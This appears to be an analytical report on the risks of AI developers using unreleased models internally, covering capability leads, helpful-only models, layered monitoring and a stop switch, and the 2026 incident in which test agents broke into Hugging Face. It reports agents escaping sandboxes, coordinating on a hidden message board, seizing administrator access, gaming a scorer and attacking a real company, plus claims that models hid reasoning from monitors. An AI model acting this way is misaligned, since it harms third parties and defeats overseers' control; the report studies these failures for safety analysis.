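A developer can also have a stronger unreleased model on the day it releases its best public one. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Five days later it announced a mathematical proof by an unreleased model. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes that model as more powerful than Astra. N+'s *¿En Qué Consiste el Problema del Milenio 'Navier Stokes'?* reports that OpenAI had been training it since 28 August. In late November, 88 days after 28 August, the press still described it as unreleased.

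Some models are never meant for release, so their lead ends only when a public model overtakes them. Axios reported in August that Anthropic does not intend to release Model 2, which its staff use "heavily" for coding and work with agents. The company described the model as a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks, though a smaller step than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos. It also said that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to release.

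Time is therefore a rough measure of the lead. It can understate the lead, as with Mythos, or overstate it when a rival releases an equally good model while the first developer is still testing its own. The difference in what the models can do is what matters for safety, and outsiders have little evidence about that except in one field.

### Evidence from mathematics

Mathematics is the best public evidence of what unreleased models can do, because a mathematician can check a proof without access to the model that produced it.

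The proof that OpenAI announced in September concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. Mathematicians had wondered whether this was possible for roughly 90 years, and the question is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. According to the company's account, quoted by Willison (2026), the model's agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step.

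The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, spent almost a year on related problems with Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. Comparing that year with 88 hours isn't a fair measure of the unreleased model's lead, because OpenAI started after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and it ran many agents at once. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on his and Alpöge's Codex sessions. OpenAI denied that its agents or researchers had seen the pair's work before publication, but N+ reports that the company did not rule out that anonymised usage data had helped to improve its models.

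On 6 October OpenAI published many more results from the same model. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* counts 722 manuscripts, which OpenAI grouped into 372 families of related results. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. If that is right, the results did not depend on using an extraordinary amount of computing power for each problem.

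Much of this remains unconfirmed. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. OpenAI has translated many of the proofs into Lean but acknowledges that the others may contain errors. It consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release, but the group has not endorsed the findings.

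The most famous result has better support. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. He had worked with an internal version of Claude, and the proof was 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separately written programs had checked the logic.

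The proof has now been certified, although the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, has not decided whether Alpöge should get it. The certification covers only the mathematics, not how much of the work Claude did. According to Alpöge in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. He is an accomplished mathematician, and an ordinary user with the same model might have made no progress. Mathematicians might also have solved the problem without AI, since Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without it, which other mathematicians are still examining.

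These results are good evidence that internal models can do things nobody has publicly shown a released model doing. They are weaker evidence of how far ahead the internal models are, because neither company has published how well its best public model does on the same problems with the same help. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has come closest to making that comparison.

### A gap on OpenAI's own scale

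Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, disclosed how well OpenAI's models predict text, including models it has not released. A language model reads a text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives each possible next token a probability. For a text of *T* tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/*T*) × Σ ln *p*(token *t* | all earlier tokens).

A lower score means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a model that scores 0.99 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens (*e*^0.99). At a score of 0.76, the number of tokens falls to 2.1.

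Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI had been giving its models open math problems for more than a year. When it upgraded to a model that scored about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began to appear one after another in a single Slack thread. This is better evidence of a jump in ability than any single proof, because the earlier models had faced the same kind of problem.

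Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the published curve as showing a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model. He also points out that the measure misses a lot of progress. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored similarly despite being almost three years apart, because most of the progress between them came from training after the first, predictive stage. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI concedes that it used little test data. The curve shows that OpenAI's internal models are ahead, but a difference in score can't be converted into a difference in danger.

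### What a month of lead is worth

The faster AI improves, the more a lead of a given length is worth. Suppose a developer's internal model is *L* months ahead of the best public one, and some ability doubles every *d* months. Then

internal ability ÷ public ability = 2^(*L*/*d*).

One published measure of how fast AI improves is the growth in models' time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In June 2026, Anthropic said it was doubling roughly every four months.

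A six-month lead like GPT-4's would give the internal model a horizon 1.8 times as long as the public model's at the older rate, and 2.8 times as long at the newer rate. If the best public model could handle tasks that take a person 16 hours, the internal model could handle tasks of about 29 hours at the older rate and 45 at the newer one. A lead of less than three and a half months now extends the horizon as much as six months used to. The six weeks between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and its announcement would lengthen the horizon by only about 27%.

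These figures are illustrative, because METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours and real models improve in jumps rather than along a smooth curve. A longer horizon is dangerous only when some harmful task, such as a complete attack on a well-defended network, is too long for the public model but short enough for the internal one. That could happen with a lead of 27% and might not happen even with a lead of 180%.

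Faster progress also helps rivals, who may need fewer months to close a lead of a given size. That doesn't help anyone who has to defend against the internal model in the meantime. Whether a leading company could use its internal models to pull further ahead depends on how much those models speed up AI research.

### What insiders told Axios

On 24 November 2026, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an investigation based on more than two dozen anonymous sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. It reported that both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. The sources said that the models had become difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning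 entirely or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

Some sources thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also a debate about whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use. Several employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of its models. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security, and said it might slow down or hold back again even if that hurt the company.

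Anonymous testimony like this is hard to weigh. Two dozen people are a small share of the companies' staff, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than satisfied ones. Mills doesn't say how many of the sources had seen the tests themselves, and some of those who described the debates worked outside the two companies. The claim that models are nearly impossible to control comes without a named model, a description of a test or a failure rate. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* adds that the investigation includes no response from executives to the charge about profits.

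Anthropic had just listed its shares on the Nasdaq, and employees who own shares don't gain from reports that the company's best products can't be sold. The sources therefore probably stood to lose money from such reports, which makes deliberate exaggeration less likely, though they could still have been mistaken.

Public evidence also supports some of what the sources said. The mathematical results confirm that unreleased models are ahead in at least one field. Two days before the investigation appeared, Pachocki wrote that he expected current methods of checking a model's alignment to become less reliable, and models to become more aware of being tested. OpenAI had already shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. It is reasonable to believe that the companies have stronger models that they do not know how to release safely. Only the sources support the claim that the models may be impossible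 to control.

Reserving the best models for internal deployment would protect the public from misuse by customers, but it would make the internal models' lead over public ones permanent. The companies might still sell limited products built on these models for business, science or mathematics. Business Today's *Stop training new models* also describes this option. Customers would then see the models' output only in a few permitted fields, while staff and their agents used the full versions.

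### What outsiders lose

When a company releases a model, outsiders learn what AI can now do. Researchers and journalists look for dangerous abilities, companies fix the weaknesses an attacker might exploit, and officials and forecasters revise their expectations. If the model stays internal, all of them depend on what the developer chooses to tell them.

Keeping a model unreleased may hinder the discovery of its abilities most of all, because developers do not know what to look for. Pachocki says it was not obvious in advance that models would become powerful at hacking and mathematics when they did. He expects more new abilities as log-perplexity falls to between 0.68 and 0.7, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. Millions of users with different jobs and interests would presumably find some of them sooner than a few thousand technical staff.

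When a developer keeps a model's abilities secret, the people who defend software against attacks lose time to prepare. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts Anthropic's report that Mythos Preview found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. An automated testing tool had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system, and wrote a working attack for it on its own. If Anthropic had kept quiet, the people who maintain such software would have had no reason to think that flaws this old were suddenly easy to find.

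Forecasts are less reliable because outsiders cannot test what an unreleased model's results mean. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* gives two readings of the Riemann proof. The first is that it is a warning sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, called the hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. The second is that the ability to prove it may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, and the same model might struggle to plan a wedding. If the model were public, researchers could begin to settle the matter in an afternoon by trying it on other work.

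Officials may react quickly once they learn something. After the Axios investigation appeared, Representative Greg Casar called on fellow Democrats to make oversight of AI companies a priority, and Senator Brian Schatz said it was indefensible to delay action until the following year. They were responding to press quotes from unnamed employees, which are a poor substitute for a model that anyone can examine.

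Public release would give better warning of misuse than of a flaw that passes from one internal model to the next. Customers would discover that a model is good at hacking or tends to deceive people, but not that it had tampered with training data inside the company, because they never give it work on that data.

### Whether competition ends the secrecy

The public may not have to wait long, because a company that keeps its best model to itself loses revenue and customers to its rivals. OpenAI, for example, seems eager to release its models. It followed GPT-6 Astra with two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, less than three weeks later. When the US government asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6, its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed but told staff that the company did not prefer this arrangement in the long term, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next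 model release* (2026).

Competition can also lead a company to withhold its best model. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* argues that once the best model is the main tool for building the next one, access to it becomes a strategic asset best kept from competitors. Anthropic has said it is withholding access for national security reasons, because it does not want foreign adversaries to use Claude against American interests. Some observers suspect another motive, which is to build a lead big enough that the company could later pause and use computing power for safety research.

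Whether a company releases a model or keeps it internal probably depends on what the model is good for. A model that mainly writes emails and answers customers' questions earns money only if people can buy it, but one that improves the company's own research may be worth more if kept internal. Competition is therefore least reliable at getting companies to release research models, which matter most to the argument that internal use carries the highest stakes.

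Even when competition forces a release, the public may not get the company's best model. Customers received Astra while OpenAI was already training its successor, and they learned about the successor only because it had solved a famous problem.

### What developers choose to tell

A developer can describe a model without releasing it. Anthropic published a detailed system card for Mythos Preview that included the model's worst incidents, and it disclosed Model 2 in a risk report. OpenAI's perplexity curve gives outsiders some idea of models still to come. Publishing it gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but Pachocki thought shared safety measures justified this. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thanked OpenAI and said it had shared more than Anthropic had.

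This is a serious objection to the argument about lost warnings, since officials may learn more from a good system card than from months of public use. But companies decide what to publish and when. Mathematical breakthroughs are good advertising, and Alpöge's announcement came in the week of Anthropic's stock-market debut. Earlier in the year, when OpenAI was already publicising what an internal model could do with open mathematical problems, *AI 162 Visions of Mythos* observed that Anthropic had so far chosen not to publicise similar work. That did not mean its models were incapable of it. OpenAI told the public about its long-running model's mathematics well before it mentioned that the model had escaped its sandbox.

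Even a cooperative company may leave out what outsiders need. The mathematicians' advisory group had urged AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing power behind their results. OpenAI published estimates of the computing power and the number of problems it had tried, but withheld the prompts and did not name the model. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell how much expert guidance the model needed, or recognise it if OpenAI later sells it.

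California's frontier AI law requires large developers to report their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but they file these reports privately with the state.

### What secrecy protects

Keeping a model internal also keeps it from attackers. A general release of Mythos Preview would have helped criminals find software flaws as much as it helped the people repairing them. It was reasonable to give up some public scrutiny to give defenders a head start.

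This is a stronger reason to withhold the model than to withhold news of its capabilities. A system card can help defenders decide which systems to repair first without giving attackers a way to break into a bank.

News of a model's abilities can also help attackers. OpenAI tried its new model on the Millennium problems partly because of rumours that someone had solved two of them, and it had a proof within days. A rumour that an AI model had found a new way into bank computers might similarly prompt criminals and rival laboratories to look for it. For such abilities, a developer might do better to warn governments and the makers of the affected software in confidence, and tell the public once they have had time to act.

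Confidential warnings reach only the people a company decides to tell. In April an official would not tell Axios whether Anthropic had briefed the Pentagon, which had been feuding with the company for months. Organisations with access to Mythos Preview could start repairing their systems at once, while a small hospital or a foreign power company had to wait for others to find and fix the flaws in its software.

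## Whether safeguards are weaker inside the developer

A developer that withholds a model from the public may still use it internally, perhaps with fewer restrictions than it would put on a product. Weaker internal safeguards are the second premise of the argument that internal use carries the highest stakes. But some safeguards, such as refusal training and filters, stop people from misusing a model, while others, such as sandboxes and monitors that read an agent's commands, stop the model from doing harm on its own initiative. A company can be lax about one kind and strict about the other.

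OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the work in a similar way. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes. During internal deployment, it tests their alignment and monitors their behaviour. During external deployment, it protects against both misuse and misalignment. The word "misuse" appears in the headings only for external deployment, which suggests that OpenAI thinks of misuse mainly as a problem with customers. However, headings are weak evidence of a company's practice, and OpenAI's safety framework does require safeguards that withstand malicious insiders.

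### Models that never refuse

Helpful-only models are the clearest case of weaker safeguards inside a company. Delaney and colleagues cite the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, where Anthropic reports that helpful-only snapshots existed alongside the standard model during training. In the virology trial, Anthropic compared people using such a snapshot with people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 and people without AI help. It also used helpful-only versions to test how well the model could evade safeguards and run influence operations.

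Testers need these versions because refusals hide ability. Suppose a test asks 100 questions about dangerous biology and counts a refusal as a wrong answer. If a model refuses a share *r* of the questions and answers a share *a* of the rest correctly, then

score = (1 − *r*) × *a*.

Developers have a legitimate reason to keep a helpful-only version of a model, one that doesn't refuse requests, for testing. A model that refuses 95% of the questions on a test and gets 80% of the others right scores 4%. A model that answers every question but knows almost nothing could get the same score. But if someone talks the knowledgeable model out of refusing, as GTG-1002 did with Claude, they get 80 correct answers per 100 questions instead of four. A developer that tested only the refusing version might conclude that the model lacked the knowledge, and protect it too lightly.

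*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should report test results from both before and after they apply safeguards, because either set alone can mislead. Results with safeguards show roughly what an ordinary customer can get from the model, while results without them show what a thief who removed the safeguards, or an employee with the helpful-only version, could get. Bowen and colleagues examined leading companies' disclosures and found that the companies rarely tested both versions, had no standard methods, and often reported results too vaguely to guide policy.

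Neither set necessarily describes the version that most staff use. An employee who writes emails with the public version is no more dangerous than a customer doing the same. The risk of misuse depends on how many people can access the unrestricted versions, and for what purposes. Delaney and colleagues think that insiders' use of helpful-only models substantially increases the potential for misuse.

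Unfiltered access can also spread well beyond the people who need it, as it did to some 50,000 people, mostly contractors, on Anthropic's feedback platforms. Anthropic also lifts its classifiers for some outside organisations after checking them, so the split between filtered and unfiltered use only roughly matches the split between customers and staff.

### When a test removes the safeguards

Tests of hacking ability raise the same problem, because a developer cannot measure how well a model attacks computers if the model refuses to attack them. Once the developer removes the refusals, only the sandbox and the monitors are left to prevent harm.

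According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, agents exploited weaknesses in shared research infrastructure during the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI's monitoring did not cover those tests. A model attempting attacks with few restraints therefore had less supervision than one fixing bugs for an employee.

OpenAI's choice made some sense beforehand. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated on staff use and on its largest reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It considered these the riskiest because they could combine a strong model with tools, sensitive systems and network access. But a cybersecurity test can combine the same things. The incident is strong evidence that internal safeguards were weaker than they needed to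 be. It is weaker evidence of how they compared with public safeguards, because developers don't normally give customers a model with its refusals removed and a set of hacking tasks.

### What agents can reach

Coding agents inside an AI company need access to its code, including the code on which later models depend. According to AINews, OpenAI's internal coding agents can access internal systems, inspect safeguards and potentially influence how future systems behave. Delaney and colleagues expect agents that automate AI research to need extensive access to a company's code, training infrastructure and computing power for experiments. They also say companies are handing code review and security monitoring to models.

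Customers can also give their own agents broad permissions, including access to bank records or hospital systems in some cases. But a customer cannot grant access to the developer's training code. Permission to inspect safeguards creates another risk, because an agent that can read how a monitor works may learn what the monitor will miss. A developer can reduce this risk by hiding the monitor's code and instructions from the agents being monitored.

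By contrast, OpenAI has tightened its internal limits on internet access. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each job, allowing some to resume under new controls and requiring further changes to others. OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for any job that executes model-written code, and has designed its network so that one breach should not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. It has also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced accounts' permanent permissions.

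These controls were incomplete at first, since a model got around them in September. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the model had used a configuration error, and that OpenAI then paused training, resuming it on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet. Anthropic has also tightened its rules, temporarily suspending some of the tests that gave models internet access, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

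A frontier model in training at OpenAI may now have less access to the outside world than an ordinary customer's agent, which the customer can connect to the internet and other software. Staff use isn't necessarily as confined, since an employee's coding agent is of little use without access to the company's systems. The tightest restrictions apply to training and risky tests, but agents doing everyday research have most of the permissions that matter for sabotage.

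### Reading what an agent thinks and does

A developer is well placed to watch its own agents. It can record every session in full, read the model's chain of thought and inspect the activity inside the network. It can also read transcripts of its own staff's work without breaching a customer's confidentiality.

OpenAI described one such system in March 2026. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that a monitor built with GPT-5.4 Thinking read the internal coding agents' reasoning and tool use after each session ended, and sent suspicious cases to people. It looked for actions that conflicted with the user's intent or the company's security rules. According to AINews, it reviewed tens of millions of interactions. This kind of review can expose a pattern of bad behaviour, but it comes too late to stop an agent from deleting a file or sending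 data out of the company.

By October the monitoring was faster and had more stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) sets out four layers, which spend little computing power on routine activity and much more on whatever looks suspicious:

1. Small classifiers called activation probes look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI has tuned them to catch as much as possible, at the price of false alarms, and passes on a random 5% of the activity that they do not flag.
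2. Another model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, looking for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate a test.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs the case. It can read the agent's whole history and run code in an isolated environment.
4. For sensitive jobs, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

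OpenAI monitors its staff's coding agents more closely than this general scheme provides for. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, skips the probes and goes straight to the model that reads reasoning. That model checks the session at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises earlier work to make room in its memory. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, because an agent may work for a long time before a turn ends.

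How much OpenAI monitors internally depends on how capable the model is. According to Diario TI's article *OpenAI*, the company monitors all tool use by Astra-level models, most jobs that use models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, and all internal Codex traffic. A modified version of the monitoring system covers only part of customers' use.

The cost of monitoring may be one reason for the difference. OpenAI put the overhead in August at roughly 20% of the computing power the monitored models use to produce their output, though the figure varied a lot between jobs. On a public product, that would raise the price or cut the profit on every monitored request. A developer can more easily absorb the cost on its own research, where the alternative may be another pause.

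This is good evidence that OpenAI monitors agents more heavily inside the company than outside it, but not that the monitoring reliably catches misbehaviour. That depends partly on how honest the models' reasoning is. If some unreleased models do write cover stories for their monitors, as Axios' sources claimed, access to the chain of thought is less useful for the models that most need watching. Network records and command logs would still help, because they record what a model did regardless of how it describes its actions.

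### A stop switch for research

A monitor is of limited use if nobody can stop the model quickly. On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping models quickly, which it describes in *Control Room*. The system covers every research job in which a model produces output, including training, evaluation and data processing. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works.

A researcher who starts a job gets an identification number for it from Control Room. If the job involves agents, it must also have an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe. The job sends its number with each request to the software that runs the model, which checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop the job, a person or a monitor cancels its permission through Control Room, and further requests then fail. Stopping a job takes up to 35 seconds because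 the software briefly stores recent permissions to handle the number of requests.

OpenAI put the switch in the software that runs the models because researchers change the code for individual jobs too often to rely on it for a critical safeguard. If Control Room fails, the models stop producing output until it is working again. The Insider reports that this rule already applied to research on frontier models at the launch, and that OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. The company also keeps checking for models started outside the system.

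The 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to stop the job. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then had up to 30 more minutes to establish that the alarm was false before they were expected to pause the activity. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after the concern was detected, and the 35 seconds would be about 1% of that time. Cutting the delay to zero, as OpenAI intends, would make little difference unless the decision to stop also became faster.

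The switch also stops only the model. CIOL points out that the rest of the research job may keep running without model output. A program that an agent had already written and started could presumably keep running too, unless something else shut it down. OpenAI has not published any independent test of Control Room, or any figures on how often it has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms.

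Control Room strengthens the case that internal safeguards are improving, but it also shows that they had lagged behind those for customers. Raj reports that OpenAI's systems for serving customers were more centralised than its internal ones and already had ways to take a model down. Until November, it may have been easier for the company to withdraw a model from hundreds of millions of customers than to stop all its research jobs using it.

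### Identity checks and outside tests

A company knows its employees far better than its customers, some of whom may be attackers with stolen access keys. Control Room's job numbers also give agents a kind of identity by tying each request for output to an approved piece of work, but they cannot show whether the agent is doing that work honestly.

Outside testers mostly examine public models, and they often get access late even to those. METR had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before its public launch, but OpenAI's staff may have been using it for longer. METR's 2026 assessment of internal models at four companies was an exception to the focus on public models.

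The table compares the safeguards by kind, with the developer and date where they matter.

| Safeguard | Inside the developer | In public use | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Anthropic kept helpful-only versions of Mythos Preview for tests (2026) | Usual in hosted products, but GTG-1002 got past Claude's (2025) | How many staff can use helpful-only versions |
| Input and output filters | Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off on its feedback platforms (May 2025 to April 2026) | Anthropic uses classifiers but exempts some approved organisations | Which filters apply to everyday staff use |
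| Tools and internet | OpenAI's coding agents can reach internal systems (March 2026); its frontier training runs offline (since October 2026) | Customers can connect agents to the internet and their own systems | How many internal agents can alter training code |
| Identity checks | Employers vet staff; OpenAI gives each research job a number (November 2026) | Anthropic checks organisations before lifting filters; stolen keys defeat account checks | How strict vetting is for the highest levels of access |
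| Monitoring | OpenAI covers all internal Codex traffic and all tool use by Astra-level models (October 2026) | OpenAI covers part of external use with a modified system (October 2026) | How much each system misses |
| Power to stop a model | OpenAI can cut off a research job within 35 seconds of a decision (November 2026) | OpenAI can take down hosted models; nobody can recall open weights | How often OpenAI has had to use Control Room |
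| Outside testing | METR examined internal models at four companies (early 2026) | METR tested GPT-5 before release (2025); anyone can test a model after release | How often outsiders test a model before staff use it |

### Who has a reason to pay for safeguards

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues thought it plausible that companies would use their most advanced systems internally with incomplete guardrails, because internal use faces less pressure from customers and less risk to reputation. They had no public evidence either way.

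Events in 2026 supply some evidence both for and against the view that safeguards are weaker inside the developer. OpenAI left its monitors off during dangerous tests, as one would expect if its incentives to use them were weak. But after the Hugging Face incident, it accepted what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research" to improve its safeguards. A company also has a selfish reason to contain its agents, because they may harm the company itself. Diario TI reports that in the July incident, the agents went on to gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

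But that incident became public because the agents attacked another company. If they had stayed inside OpenAI, customers and reporters might never have known, and the pressure to spend a fifth more on computing would have been weaker. Self-interest also gives a company reason to prevent only the losses it expects to bear itself. A developer can protect its trade secrets carefully and still do too little to prevent a disaster that would mostly harm other people.

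Other dangerous industries do not rely on customers for this pressure. Stix and colleagues reviewed the rules for biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, and found limits on who may use a dangerous product inside the organisation and for what. AI developers have begun to write some limits of their own. Delaney and colleagues cite a Google DeepMind framework that describes possible measures for internal uses in which a model might undermine human control. These measures are only illustrative, and outsiders cannot easily tell how fully the company applies them.

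### What is left of the premise

The claim that safeguards are weaker inside the developer is strongest for misuse by people. Staff with a helpful-only or unfiltered model lack a barrier that most customers face, and one such person is enough to do serious harm. The claim is weaker for staff who use a model with its ordinary restrictions, who may be a much larger group.

Safeguards against harm that a model does on its own initiative were weaker inside OpenAI during its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, but probably not for its most capable models by the end of the year. Those models now work under closer monitoring than most customers' agents. Internal use could still carry the highest stakes, because an internal agent can do more damage with each action that gets past the monitors. Suppose internal monitoring misses 1% of harmful acts and public monitoring misses 10%. If internal and public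 agents attempt the same number of harmful acts, internal use causes more harm when its average missed act is more than ten times as severe. The damage from an agent that can corrupt the next model's training could easily exceed that threshold.

It is harder to establish whether internal safeguards are strong enough for the access they guard than whether they are weaker than public ones, because this requires evidence of how often they fail, not just a list of them. Each company also has to be judged separately. OpenAI built much of its present system after a serious failure, and its precautions do not contain an equally capable model at another developer that has not yet had such a failure.

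## Whether misbehaviour inside a developer is noticed and contained

The best evidence of how well internal safeguards work is their past failures, some of which are now public. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Anthropic, Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had hacked real companies during tests.

### Two months of warnings

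The Hugging Face attack grew out of ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks that OpenAI used to measure what its models could do. In each task, an agent has to use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. OpenAI ran the tasks in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access, and each agent was supposed to work alone.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its filters against hacking switched off. As far as the investigators could tell, neither was a helpful-only model, and OpenAI had not built the research model to display dangerous behaviour. Two of the three investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another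 AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but used its models for free in their analysis.

The misbehaviour began during training, two months before the attack. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that received a spreadsheet task on 8 May and could not complete it without files it had no way to reach. On 12 May an agent with a similar problem left a note asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board on an internal service that supplied agents with software. By 26 May agents had also reached the internet.

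OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and the staff who responded traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and recognised that agents were using the service as a message board. They advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed the service, another investigation found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI blocked the weakness it had found and rebuilt the service, which also erased the board. It restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were communicating again.

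Some staff had seen both the board and the internet access six weeks before the attack, but the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the board or understand its importance, so more alarms alone would not have solved this problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded earlier to some early signals.

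The public account also changed. In early August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI researchers said the models had used a message board before the breach without the company's knowledge. Three weeks later, the technical report stated that some staff had known about the board since May.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. About 1,200 of them found the new board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those 1,200 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in.

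The agents most involved had tasks that they could not solve. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 are 22% of the total but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some were impossible because the specified weakness gave no way to reach the flag.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check their records to see whether they had used the intended weakness. They spent days trying to deceive this check, although OpenAI's version of the test did not include it and would have given them full marks for the flags alone.

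Wijk and colleagues think this was also the main motive for the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked. OpenAI thinks the search for solutions to the tasks mattered more. On either account, the agents were trying to get a better score, and neither describes an attempt to gain lasting power.

Trying to get a better score still led the models to acquire considerable power for a time. Some stopped working on their own tasks to collect passwords and access that might be useful to the group. Others ran experiments that would probably ruin their own scores so that the rest could learn from the results. OpenAI later had to remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created. This is a limited example of instrumental convergence, in which AI systems seek resources whatever their final goal. It suggests that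 a model can take control of other people's computer systems without having a long-term plan.

One agent called the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning and declined to join. Another objected that its instructions did not cover real companies, but went ahead after a different agent, which had no authority to approve anything, posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents learned to work together on shared tasks.

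This makes it harder to estimate risk by observing single agents. Suppose each of 1,200 agents had a 1% chance of starting an attack, so that a test of one agent alone would find it well behaved 99 times in 100. If no agent influenced the others, about 12 would start an attack. If each would also join an attack that another had started, nearly all of them would take part whenever at least one started an attack, and the probability of that is almost 100%.

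### The victim noticed first

The main attack ran from 11 to 13 July. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the intrusion with AI-assisted monitoring of its own systems. It shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and made the attack public on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. It suggested that the attacker might have used an open-weight model or a commercial model with its restrictions bypassed, but did not mention the possibility that a developer's internal test had gone wrong.

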